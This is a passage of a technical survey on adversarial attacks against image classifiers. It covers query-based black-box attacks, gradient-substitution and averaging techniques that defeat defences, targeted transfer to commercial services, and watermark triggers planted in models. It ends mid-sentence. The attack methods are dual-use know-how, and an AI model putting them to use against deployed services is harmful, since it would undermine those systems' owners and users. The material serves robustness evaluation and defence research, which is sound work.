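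On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO nearly matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Its untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 always succeeded, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box attack. Its targeted attacks succeeded 96.8% of the time, with a mean distance of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the white-box attack. On Inception-v3, ZOO's untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with perturbations about three times as large as the white-box attack's.

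In a targeted test on Inception-v3, Chen, Zhang and colleagues made the network label a photograph of a bagel "grand piano". The attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries. They deliberately chose a hard image, on which the untargeted attack had failed, and an unlikely target, so this single case doesn't show how many queries a typical targeted attack needs.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead use natural evolution strategies (NES). Their estimate is almost the same as SPSA's, but the entries of each direction come from a bell curve:

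ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here P(t | x) is the probability of target class t, and σ sets the size of the random changes. The formula estimates the gradient of the target's average probability over noisy copies of the image. The attacker then takes PGD steps using the sign of ĝ. On Inception-v3, with randomly chosen targets and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and needed a median of 11,550 queries.

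Changing several inputs together also saves queries. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues divide the inputs into random groups and estimate the average derivative for each group. If both inputs in the three-class example form one group, the estimate is (−3.5, −3.5). The values are slightly wrong, but both signs are right, and a sign step uses only the signs.

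| Attack | Dataset | Goal | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | ImageNet | untargeted | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| NES | ImageNet | targeted | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| One input at a time | CIFAR-10 | untargeted | 100% | 61,440 |
| One input at a time | CIFAR-10 | targeted | 100% | 61,440 |
| Groups of 8 inputs | CIFAR-10 | untargeted | 99% | 7,680 |
| Groups of 8 inputs | CIFAR-10 | targeted | 97% | about 8,000 |
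| SPSA | CIFAR-10 | untargeted | 88% | 7,680 |

(The ZOO figure counts two queries for each updated value. ZOO minimises the perturbation while the others work within a budget, so its row is not directly comparable.)

Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that grouping works better than SPSA. But their SPSA used about 4,000 steps with one direction each, whereas Uesato and colleagues averaged thousands of directions per step. SPSA's perturbations also had a smaller average ℓ2 norm than grouping's, 44 compared with 81 (on a 0 to 255 pixel scale). Uesato and colleagues think the choice of estimator matters little, and their comparison mostly supports that for SPSA and NES. Both methods reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy to 2% when they averaged 2,048 estimates per step. ZOO reduced it to 43%, but the version tested lacked ZOO's ImageNet refinements.

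Gradient estimates based on scores fail if the scores barely change when the input does. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the reported probabilities to two decimal places, none of their attacks, with settings unchanged, succeeded more than 28% of the time. The three-class classifier with logits multiplied by 1,000 is an extreme case, because all the score differences near the origin are zero. Hiding score changes in this way protects the model only from attacks that need the scores.

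### Estimates from labels alone

A label tells the attacker only which side of a decision boundary an input is on. Ilyas and colleagues therefore add random noise to the current image many times and measure how often the model returns the target label. That share rises gradually as the image moves deeper into the target class, so NES can estimate its gradient. The search starts from a real image of the target class, which already gets the target label, and gradually moves closer to the original image.

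With access only to labels, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images and took a median of 2.7 million queries. When the model also reported the top class's score, the success rate was 93.6% and the median fell to 49,624 queries. One commercial image service charged about $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the median label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 per image.

HopSkipJump uses labels more efficiently by working right at the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, begin an untargeted attack by mixing noise into the original image until the model misclassifies it, and a targeted attack with an image from the target class. Each iteration then has three parts:

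1. **Find the boundary.** A binary search along the line between the original and the current image finds a point just on the adversarial side.
2. **Estimate the direction.** The attacker tries B short steps in random directions u_b and sets φ_b to +1 if the result is adversarial and −1 if it isn't. The estimate is the sum of (φ_b − φ̄)u_b divided by B − 1, where φ̄ is the average of all the φ_b.
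3. **Jump.** The attacker moves along the estimated direction, deeper into the adversarial region. If the jump ends outside that region, the attacker halves it until it doesn't.

Subtracting φ̄ reduces noise when the point is slightly off the boundary and most of the steps get the same label.

Suppose an untargeted attack on the three-class example starts at (1, 0), which the classifier labels B. Binary search towards the origin finds the boundary at (0.333, 0), a distance of 0.333. Testing eight evenly spaced directions around that point gives an estimated direction of (0.38, 0.92), while the true direction is (0.6, 0.8). A jump of length 0.333 leads to about (0.461, 0.308), and another binary search brings the input back to (0.176, 0.118). The distance is now 0.212, close to the minimum of 0.2.

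The table shows median ℓ2 distances after different numbers of queries:

| Dataset and network | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| MNIST | targeted | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
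| ImageNet, ResNet | targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The targeted distances on ImageNet are large partly because the search was unfinished and still improving after 25,000 queries. Starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can also trap the search far from the best solution.

Gradient masking does little to stop HopSkipJump. Against defensive distillation on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3. Randomised defences are harder to attack because the same input can get different labels, which leaves no sharp boundary for binary search to find. The researchers had to loosen the search's tolerance against one such defence. They add that a service could hinder all attacks of this type by limiting queries near the boundary or answering "unknown" when its confidence is low.

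### Recent query-based attacks

Many recent label-only attacks search over directions, or rays, from the original image. For each ray, a binary search measures how far the input must move before its label changes. This distance can vary smoothly with the direction even though the label changes abruptly, so the attacker can estimate the gradient of the distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) saves queries by using other models to find promising directions, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search.

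A targeted attacker must first find a ray that reaches the target class. In the three-class example, the ray through (1, 1) enters B but never reaches C. *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on this initial search, which it identifies as an important part of designing targeted label-only attacks.

Aiming at one class can help an untargeted attacker too. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports that attacks that only push down the true class's probability drift between wrong classes and waste queries on ones they later abandon. It proposes running such an attack briefly, then aiming at whichever wrong class is ahead. In 4,500 runs with three attacks on five ImageNet classifiers, this was nearly as efficient as an ideal choice of target. Attacks that use the margin loss have less to gain, because that loss already tends to follow the highest-scoring wrong class.

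### Substituting a gradient

An attacker with the model's weights can often avoid estimating gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for models that contain a step r with no useful derivative. The attacker finds a smooth function g that gives nearly the same output as r, then runs the real model forwards, including r, but uses the derivative of g in place of r's during backpropagation.

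Many defences are meant to leave an image looking almost unchanged, so the simplest choice is g(x) = x. Its derivative is 1, so the pseudo-gradient is the classifier's gradient at the processed input r(x), applied directly to x.

For the classifier that rounds to one decimal place, this gives (−3, −4) at the origin, where the true gradient is zero. With sign steps of 0.04, both inputs go through these values:

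| Step | Each input | After rounding | B's logit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.1 | −0.3 | A |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.1 | −0.3 | A |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |

The forward pass must keep the real step. An attacker who ignored rounding might stop at (0.145, 0.145), just past the boundary of the unrounded classifier, but the real system rounds that point to (0.1, 0.1) and outputs A. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Even when BPDA works, it often needs more iterations, because each update uses a slightly wrong gradient.

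By 2019 BPDA had defeated a series of defences, and *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) notes that it reduced many of them to 0% accuracy. BPDA fails when the stand-in is a poor match. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) tested it on six older preprocessing defences. Five fell below 5% accuracy after 50 rounds, but new defences, which changed the image randomly and more drastically, held up. The paper attributes this to the large difference between the original image x and the processed image g(x), which breaks the assumption that g(x) = x. The new defences therefore resist this particular stand-in, but a better one might still defeat them.

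Some inputs are themselves discrete. A PDF file either contains a keyword or doesn't, and text is made of whole words. An attacker can handle such inputs with a straight-through estimate, which applies the same idea to the choice of input. For a PDF, the attacker keeps a continuous number u for each keyword, includes the keyword if u is at least 0.5, and updates u with the classifier's gradient as if there were no threshold.

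The gradient can mislead here because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while the input can only jump from 0 to 1. Suppose a keyword contributes u − 2u² to the score the attacker wants to raise, where u is 1 if the keyword is present and 0 if it is absent. The slope at 0 is 1, so adding the keyword looks helpful, but the jump to 1 lowers the score by 1. An attacker therefore has to test the actual discrete input, and may do better by trying individual changes directly.

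### Averaging over random transformations

If a defence transforms each input at random, a perturbation tailored to one transformation may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the average loss over the set of transformations. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for physical objects, which may be photographed from many angles. At each step, the attacker samples some transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. Each gradient is exact for a randomly sampled version of the model, so the average is an estimate in the same sense as SPSA's.

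Suppose a defence swaps the two inputs of the three-class example half the time. Without the swap, the point (0.12, 0.16) lies on the boundary with B. With it, B's logit is −0.04 and the classifier outputs A. The gradient of B's logit is (3, 4) without the swap and (4, 3) with it, so the average is (3.5, 3.5). Following the average gradient leads to (1/7, 1/7), which lies on the boundary in both cases. The ℓ2 distance rises only from 0.2 to 0.202.

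Uesato and colleagues used this method to break the defence that randomly resized and padded images. Its designers had tested it with 21 fixed patterns of resizing and padding, and a perturbation could work on those patterns but fail on others. Attack libraries now include the method. For instance, the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) averages predictions and gradients over a chosen number of transformations. If the random step also lacks a derivative, attackers combine EOT with BPDA.

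EOT multiplies the computation in every step by the number of samples, and with too few samples the average is noisy. Gradients can also cancel out. If a defence reverses the signs of both inputs half the time, the margin gradients at the origin are (−3, −4) and (3, 4), which average to zero. But the classifier is wrong every time at (0.7, 0), where it outputs B without the reversal and C with it. An attack that starts at the origin and follows the average margin gradient would never find this point, though a random start might help.

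### Telling masking from robustness

A common sign of gradient masking is that adversarial examples made on another model succeed more often than white-box attacks, which have full access to the target model and so should do at least as well. *Fluently Lying* (2026) uses this test on an object detector and finds that the white-box attacks succeed more often, which is evidence against masking. But it did not try query-based attacks, which could have found errors that both other kinds of attack missed.

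*Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images before classification. When random noise replaced the defence's gradient, the attack did about as well as before. The original gradient was therefore no more useful than noise, and the paper attributes the apparent robustness to gradient masking. It also recommends testing with larger budgets, because if a model fails under them, its accuracy at small budgets is more likely to come from real robustness.

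Another test compares the computed gradient with finite differences. *DRIFT* (2025) applies it to its own defence for ImageNet models, along ten random directions per image, using BPDA and EOT to compute the gradients. The two slopes usually differed by only 0.001 to 0.01, and the gradients neither vanished nor exploded. Agreement between the slopes doesn't by itself show that the gradient is useful to an attack. In the rescaled three-class example, they agree only because the cross-entropy gradient and its finite differences are both zero. Checking the gradient's size as well, as *DRIFT* does, rules out that failure, but the loss landscape could still lead an attack in the wrong direction over longer distances.

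Query-based attacks are a more independent check, provided they have enough queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that HopSkipJump succeeded in only 18.7% of cases against its malware detector, with an average of 1,923 queries. Square Attack, the random search used in AutoAttack, succeeded in 24.3%, with an average of 2,847. The paper treats similar results across attack types as a sign of genuine robustness. The results are consistent with that, but a few thousand queries is far fewer than the 50,000 that HopSkipJump received in some of its original tests.

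Masking still appears in models that nobody designed to resist attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in classifiers for voting data, which often put all their probability on one of two classes. Limited floating-point precision then turned their gradients into zeros. A modified version of the DLR loss overcame the problem. (The standard untargeted version needs a third-highest logit, which a two-class model doesn't have.)

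Newer defences can also make the gradient hard to compute correctly. Some use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to clean an input over many steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes work showing that standard implementations return wrong gradients for these defences and that a corrected implementation is now available. The review classifies research on masking as "still evolving", with no single test procedure that covers all of deterministic defences, random defences, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

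## What choosing the wrong class costs

Choosing the wrong class in advance never reduces the smallest perturbation an attack needs, and can make it anywhere from slightly to many times larger. In the white-box tests below, a targeted attack usually needs an ℓ2 perturbation between 1.3 and 7 times as large as an untargeted one. Targeting is a much greater disadvantage when an attacker makes the example on one model and tries it on another, because the second model often assigns it a wrong class other than the one the attacker chose.

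### Distances to the easiest and hardest class

Carlini and Wagner measured the gap in 2016, on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Their attack reached its target every time, so missing failures do not distort these mean distances:

| Dataset | Norm | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
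| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | ℓ0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

(The paper labels the outer ImageNet columns "untargeted" and "least likely", though its text describes the easiest and hardest of 100 random targets.)

In ℓ2, the hardest class is 1.9 times as far away as the easiest on MNIST, 3 times on CIFAR-10 and 7 times on ImageNet. The ℓ0 gap on ImageNet is far larger, with 48 changed pixels for the easiest class and 5,200 for the hardest. The ℓ∞ gap there looks small partly because the distance to the easiest class, 0.004, is one brightness level out of 255, the smallest change possible in a valid image. The hardest class needs between two and three levels on average, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim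 that changing the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any label.

Weaker attacks often fail when they must produce a chosen class. The one-step sign attack caused some error on every ImageNet photograph once the researchers searched for a large enough budget, but it reached a random target on only 2% of them and the hardest target on none.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, measured both goals on defended models. Their attack starts from an image that already has an acceptable wrong label and follows the decision boundary towards the original. It found these median ℓ2 distances:

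| Model | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 1.62 | 2.31 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.07 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 seems to push all the wrong classes away by roughly similar factors. Both distances are about four times as large as for Carlini and Wagner's undefended network, and the ratio between them is slightly smaller. However, the networks differ, and one study reports medians while the other reports means. Logit pairing has the largest ratio, but other researchers had already broken that defence, reducing its accuracy under attack from the claimed 27.9% to 0.6%.

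The choice of attack can affect the distance required more than whether the attack is targeted. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a median distance of 3.24 to cause any error, while Brendel and colleagues' attack reached a chosen class at 1.70. Anyone comparing a weak untargeted attack with a strong targeted one could wrongly conclude that choosing the class makes the attack easier.

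### The number of classes and their position

Part of the gap is arithmetic. Suppose the distance to each wrong class is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 1 and 3. A random target is then 2 away on average, however many classes there are. The nearest class is also 2 away on average if there is only one wrong class, but 1.2 away if there are nine and 1.002 away if there are 999. The ratio of the random target's average distance to the nearest class's rises from 1 to 1.67 and then to almost 2, with most of the increase coming from the first few classes.

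On these assumptions, going from ten classes to 1,000 would increase the ratio by only about 20%, but in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 results it rises from 1.9 on CIFAR-10 to 3.0 on ImageNet. The distances on ImageNet are probably more spread out, since a photograph of one dog breed has several similar breeds nearby and hundreds of unrelated objects farther away. The ratio also differs between MNIST (1.3) and CIFAR-10 (1.9), although both have ten classes.

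The directions that an attack explores from an input may also lead to only a few classes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) changed a photograph of an anemone fish along one network's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. Across the resulting plane of images, each of five ImageNet networks assigned between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. A targeted attack confined to that plane would fail for at least 97.9% of classes. The missing classes may well be close in other directions, since one plane is a minute part of the input space. But a one-step attack explores only a line, which helps explain why it so rarely reaches a chosen class.

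### Trying the example on another model

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker did not use to make it. For a targeted example, the second model has to give the label the attacker chose. Any image that gets this label also counts as an untargeted success, so for the same set of images the targeted transfer rate can't be higher than the untargeted one.

Liu and colleagues tested both goals on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly. They hand-picked target labels far in meaning from the true label. They first made each example on one network and tried it on the other four. Then they made examples by raising the target's average probability across four networks, and tried them on the fifth. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

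| Made on | Goal | Success on an unseen network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | any error | 61–95% | about 23 |
| One network | chosen label | 0–4% | about 23 |
| Four networks | any error | 94–100% | about 17 |
| Four networks | chosen label | 11–46% | about 30 |

Using four networks made targeted transfer possible, but the attack still succeeded less than half the time, with a much larger change to the image. The researchers also sent the targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose model and label set they did not know. Of the images made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true one, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For images made on one network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye, so these figures are approximate.

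Their plots of the anemone fish suggest a reason. The boundary around the correct class had a similar position in all five networks, so a change that left the correct region in one network tended to leave it in the others. Beyond that boundary, the networks assigned different wrong labels, especially far from the original image. To transfer, a targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular wrong class in the other networks, whereas an untargeted attack only has to leave the correct region.

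### Why the chosen label gets lost

Targeted attacks transferred poorly in earlier studies partly because they were stopped too early. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) point out that these studies typically ran both targeted and untargeted attacks for 20 iterations or fewer, although targeted transfer takes much longer to level off. The usual cross-entropy loss also limited transfer, because its gradient vanishes once the source model assigns high probability to the target class. This is harmless in a white-box attack, but for transfer the attacker wants to keep optimizing, since an example that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's.

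The researchers therefore maximised the target class's logit directly, which gives a gradient of constant size with respect to that logit. They tested 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels out of 255. They built attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121, both ImageNet networks. Attacks using cross-entropy produced the chosen label 26.9% of the time after 20 iterations and 42.6% after 300. With the logit loss, the rates were 29.3% and 72.5%. Transfer to Inception-v3, whose design is less similar to ResNet-50's, reached only 9.4%.

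The choice of target matters here too. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank in the model's scores for the original image, where the correct class ranks first:

| Target's rank | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Logit loss | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |

A test that used only the second-ranked class would have favoured cross-entropy, which does much worse on every other target in the table.

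The logit attack got Google's commercial image-recognition service to return the target label for 18 of 100 images and to drop the true label for 51. The service could return up to ten labels, so a targeted attack counted as a success even if the correct label was also returned. If the target had been required to come first, the success rate would have been at most 18%.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, found that other models often still assign the original label to an image altered by a targeted attack. In one example, an attack altered a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, so that it would be classified as "church". The source model's confidence in "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to 0, but a second model's confidence in "bulbul" was still 0.87. Other labels that scored highly on the source model also tended to score highly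 on other models, and any of them can outscore the target label.

Zeng and colleagues' attack lowers the true label's logit while raising the target's, then suppresses ten other high-scoring labels. To avoid weakening the target, it removes any part of this suppression that would work against the first step. The attack raised the targeted success rate on ResNet-50 from 42.6% to 48.1% for examples made on DenseNet-121. The least likely class was usually a harder target than a random one, but it was often easier when Inception-v3 was the source model. They found that the original label returned less often in those cases.

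Zhao and colleagues offer the broader explanation that a chosen label transfers only if the perturbation contains features of the target class that many models have learned. An untargeted attack can succeed with features that mean nothing to a person. When the researchers removed the limit on perturbation size, their perturbations began to resemble the target class. The explanation fits the results, though visual resemblance is fairly weak evidence for it.

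Transfer may get harder still as the number of possible outputs grows. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, proposes this as the reason targeted attacks on transcription rarely transfer. CIFAR-10 has ten possible labels, while there are about 10²⁶ possible five-word English transcriptions.

Targeted transfer has improved since. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) starts from a finished adversarial example and adjusts it further. With cross-entropy as the starting attack and DenseNet-121 as the source model, this raised the targeted success rate on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. With ResNet-50 as the source, the rate reached 60.2% on VGG-16 but only 13.6% on Inception-v3. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still lists vanishing gradients and the return of the original label among the difficulties specific to targeted transfer.

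Untargeted attacks now nearly always transfer between undefended models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, examples made on ResNet-50 with the strongest method based on transforming the input or model fooled VGG-16 98.8% of the time, Inception-v3 98.7%, and an adversarially trained model 60.9%. The comparison with the 2024 tests is rough because the set-ups differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap for Inception-v3. The benchmark runs targeted attacks for 300 iterations and untargeted ones for 10, in line with Zhao and colleagues' advice.

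### Aiming at a class to find any error

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can fail may still aim at particular classes. The untargeted margin loss follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class may lead nowhere. Suppose the input is a single number x, starting at 0, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.6. The true class is A, and the logits are

z_A = 0

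z_B = −0.5 + 2x − 2.5x²

z_C = −1 − 2x

At the start, B has the highest logit of the wrong classes, and that logit rises as x increases. An untargeted search with small steps therefore moves right and stops at x = 0.4, where z_B peaks at −0.1 and the classifier is still correct. A search aimed at C moves left and finds an error as soon as x falls below −0.5.

Restarting the untargeted search from a random point can also work. C is the closest rival at any start left of about −0.117, so around 40% of random starts within the budget would succeed. Targeting each class in turn is more systematic, and the search then follows one fixed difference between two logits instead of a maximum that can switch between classes.

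A multi-targeted attack runs a targeted attack toward each of several wrong classes and counts any misclassification as a success. AutoAttack uses this approach for 1,800 of the 1,900 gradient iterations its settings allow per image, with 900 each for its targeted versions of Auto-PGD and FAB.

On ImageNet, AutoAttack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are a sensible place to start but not always the nearest. DeepFool's distance estimate also accounts for the slope, but it needs a gradient for every class it considers, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. *Opportunistic Target Selection*, described earlier, instead uses a short untargeted run to choose the class.

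### When targeted searches earn their queries

The ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers* give some evidence on when these searches are worth their cost. For each attack, Scionis and colleagues could spend queries on a basic untargeted run, up to five random restarts, or runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Their step-by-step selection method, which buys the most improvement per query, had divided 12,000 queries per input as follows:

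| Norm | Basic runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

With a budget of 4,000 queries, the method allocated none to targeted runs in any norm. With 8,000, it allocated 2,800 to targeted runs in ℓ0 and 2,200 in ℓ2, but still none in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. For an evaluator with few queries and a similar set of attacks, basic runs and restarts are therefore the better first use of queries. With more queries, targeted runs become worthwhile in ℓ0 and ℓ2.

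A zero in the table means that another allocation offered more improvement per query at each step, not that targeted runs found nothing. The rules also disadvantaged some targeted runs, because a lower-scoring class could never receive more queries than the class ranked above it. If the fifth class was the useful one, the method had to give each of the first four at least as many queries. And since it looked only one allocation ahead, it could miss a group of runs that would have been worthwhile together.

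The ℓ∞ result seems to conflict with two others. In AttackBench, which tested attacks one at a time, a multi-targeted version of Auto-PGD came first in ℓ∞. AutoAttack, which aims most of its gradient steps at particular classes, was also slightly stronger than the ensemble at its usual ℓ∞ budget. When several attacks are combined, restarts and different losses may find most of the errors that targeted searches find, which would explain the difference from AttackBench. AutoAttack's small lead could come from its targeted searches, but it could also come from concentrating on a single budget, since the ensemble is designed to match the whole curve.

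These allocations don't measure how hard it is to reach a chosen class, because a run aimed at "cat" that ended in "truck" counted the same as one that reached "cat".

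## Watermark triggers as trained-in targeted misclassification

The owner of a watermarked model also needs it to give particular wrong answers, but gets them through training. A trigger set consists of the inputs that should produce these answers, paired with their chosen labels.

### Planting and checking a trigger set

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used 100 abstract images as triggers and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile" for one of them. They added two triggers to every training batch, so the network learned them alongside the real photographs.

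The watermarked network gave the chosen label for all 100 images. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 gave it for 7, and one trained on CIFAR-100 for 1, about what guessing would produce. Accuracy on real photographs hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 93.42% without the watermark and 93.81% with it.

Another approach, from Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, gives every trigger the same target class. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey and retest of watermarks, describe its three kinds of trigger:

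- **Content:** images of one source class, all with the same secret mark, such as a white square.
- **Noise:** images with a secret pattern of random noise added.
- **Unrelated:** images from another domain, such as cars for a model that classifies animals.

To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the triggers and counts how often it returns the chosen labels, which requires access only to the model's predicted labels. Adi and colleagues also have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the triggers and labels beforehand. The commitment hides them until the owner reveals them, and the owner can't change them after publishing it. This stops people from querying someone else's model and presenting its answers as their own watermark. Whoever carries out the check sees the triggers and could use them to train the watermark out of the model, so the basic version needs a trusted party,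 such as a judge.

### How a trigger differs from an adversarial example

Both a trigger and a targeted adversarial example lead to a wrong answer that somebody chose, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Targeted adversarial example | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What someone changed | the input | the weights, and often the input too |
| Error in models not trained for it | already there, and may transfer | should be rare |
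| Size of the change | small | any size, often visible |
| Secrecy | not needed | essential |
| Inputs covered by one pattern | usually one | often a whole class |

*Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses the distinction in the first row to separate watermarks from fingerprints, which identify a model without modifying it. If the owner retrained the model without the triggers, the new model would lack the watermark but still have adversarial examples, though not necessarily the same ones.

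The second row matters most for proving ownership, because an error that ordinary models also make is no evidence of theft. Jia and colleagues give the example of drawing a horizontal line across the top of a handwritten "1". Even a model without a watermark would classify the result as a "7", so the line is a bad trigger for that class.

An attacker keeps the perturbation small so that people won't notice it. The owner has less reason to, and Adi and colleagues' abstract images have no perturbation at all because they aren't altered versions of other images. But a visible mark makes it easier for a thief to spot the owner's queries or imitate the trigger. *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis* (Liu, Wu and Zhang, 2022) therefore hides the mark in the middle-to-low frequencies of the image, where it is hard to see.

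Triggers also vary in how many inputs they cover. A white square can work on any image of the source class, including images the model has never seen. Adi and colleagues' network instead memorises each trigger separately. They chose the images and labels at random, so someone who discovers a few triggers learns nothing about the rest.

### Why ordinary triggers disappear when a thief copies the model

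A thief who extracts a model trains a new one on its answers, and those answers may carry no information about the trigger. Jia and colleagues show this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It uses the task from the start of this report, where an input belongs to class 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The trigger is x₂ = −1, and the watermarked network should output class 1 for it at any value of x₁.

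Write R(v) for the larger of v and 0. The network computes this score and outputs class 1 if it is positive:

victim: z = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

For ordinary inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. When x₂ is −1, it simplifies to x₁, so the network outputs class 1 for any positive x₁. The thief queries only ordinary inputs, for which the network gives the same answers as one with no watermark. In Jia and colleagues' example, the copy learns

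copy: z = 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1

This is close to the correct rule between 0 and 1. But when x₂ is −1, the score is at most −0.04, so the copy outputs class 0 and no longer has the watermark.

A small adversarial change does carry over to the copy. Adding 0.06 to each coordinate of the class 0 point (0.40, 0.50) moves it to (0.46, 0.56), which both networks put in class 1. Setting x₂ to −1 instead gives (0.40, −1), which the victim puts in class 1 and the copy in class 0. The thief has to reproduce the decision boundary to get a useful model, but not the victim's behavior at x₂ = −1.

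In larger networks, the trigger may also rely on different neurons from those used for ordinary inputs. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on MNIST, with a white square as the trigger. Marked images activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. However, sharing neurons doesn't guarantee that a copy will keep the watermark. In the two-input network, the term R(x₂ + 2) helps classify both ordinary inputs and the trigger, but the copy still lost the watermark.

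*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in the conventional neural networks it used for comparison. On four datasets, the watermarked networks gave the chosen label for an average of at least 49.7 of 50 triggers. Copies trained on their labels agreed with them on 91% to 99% of ordinary inputs but matched only 3.0 to 7.7 triggers, which is close to chance.

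The result can differ if the thief queries unusual inputs. In *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, a 2023 paper, the thief trained the copy on data from outside the original task, using the full probabilities the original model returned. The trigger still worked more than 90% of the time on the copy of a CIFAR-10 model, though the copy was less accurate on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the probabilities themselves carried information about the trigger.

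### Entangled Watermark Embedding

Jia and colleagues' method, Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), trains the model to process marked inputs and ordinary inputs of the target class in similar ways. A thief who copies how the model handles the target class should then copy the watermark too.

EWE measures this similarity with the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL). Take N inputs, some marked and some from the target class, and let hᵢ be the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces for input i. Then

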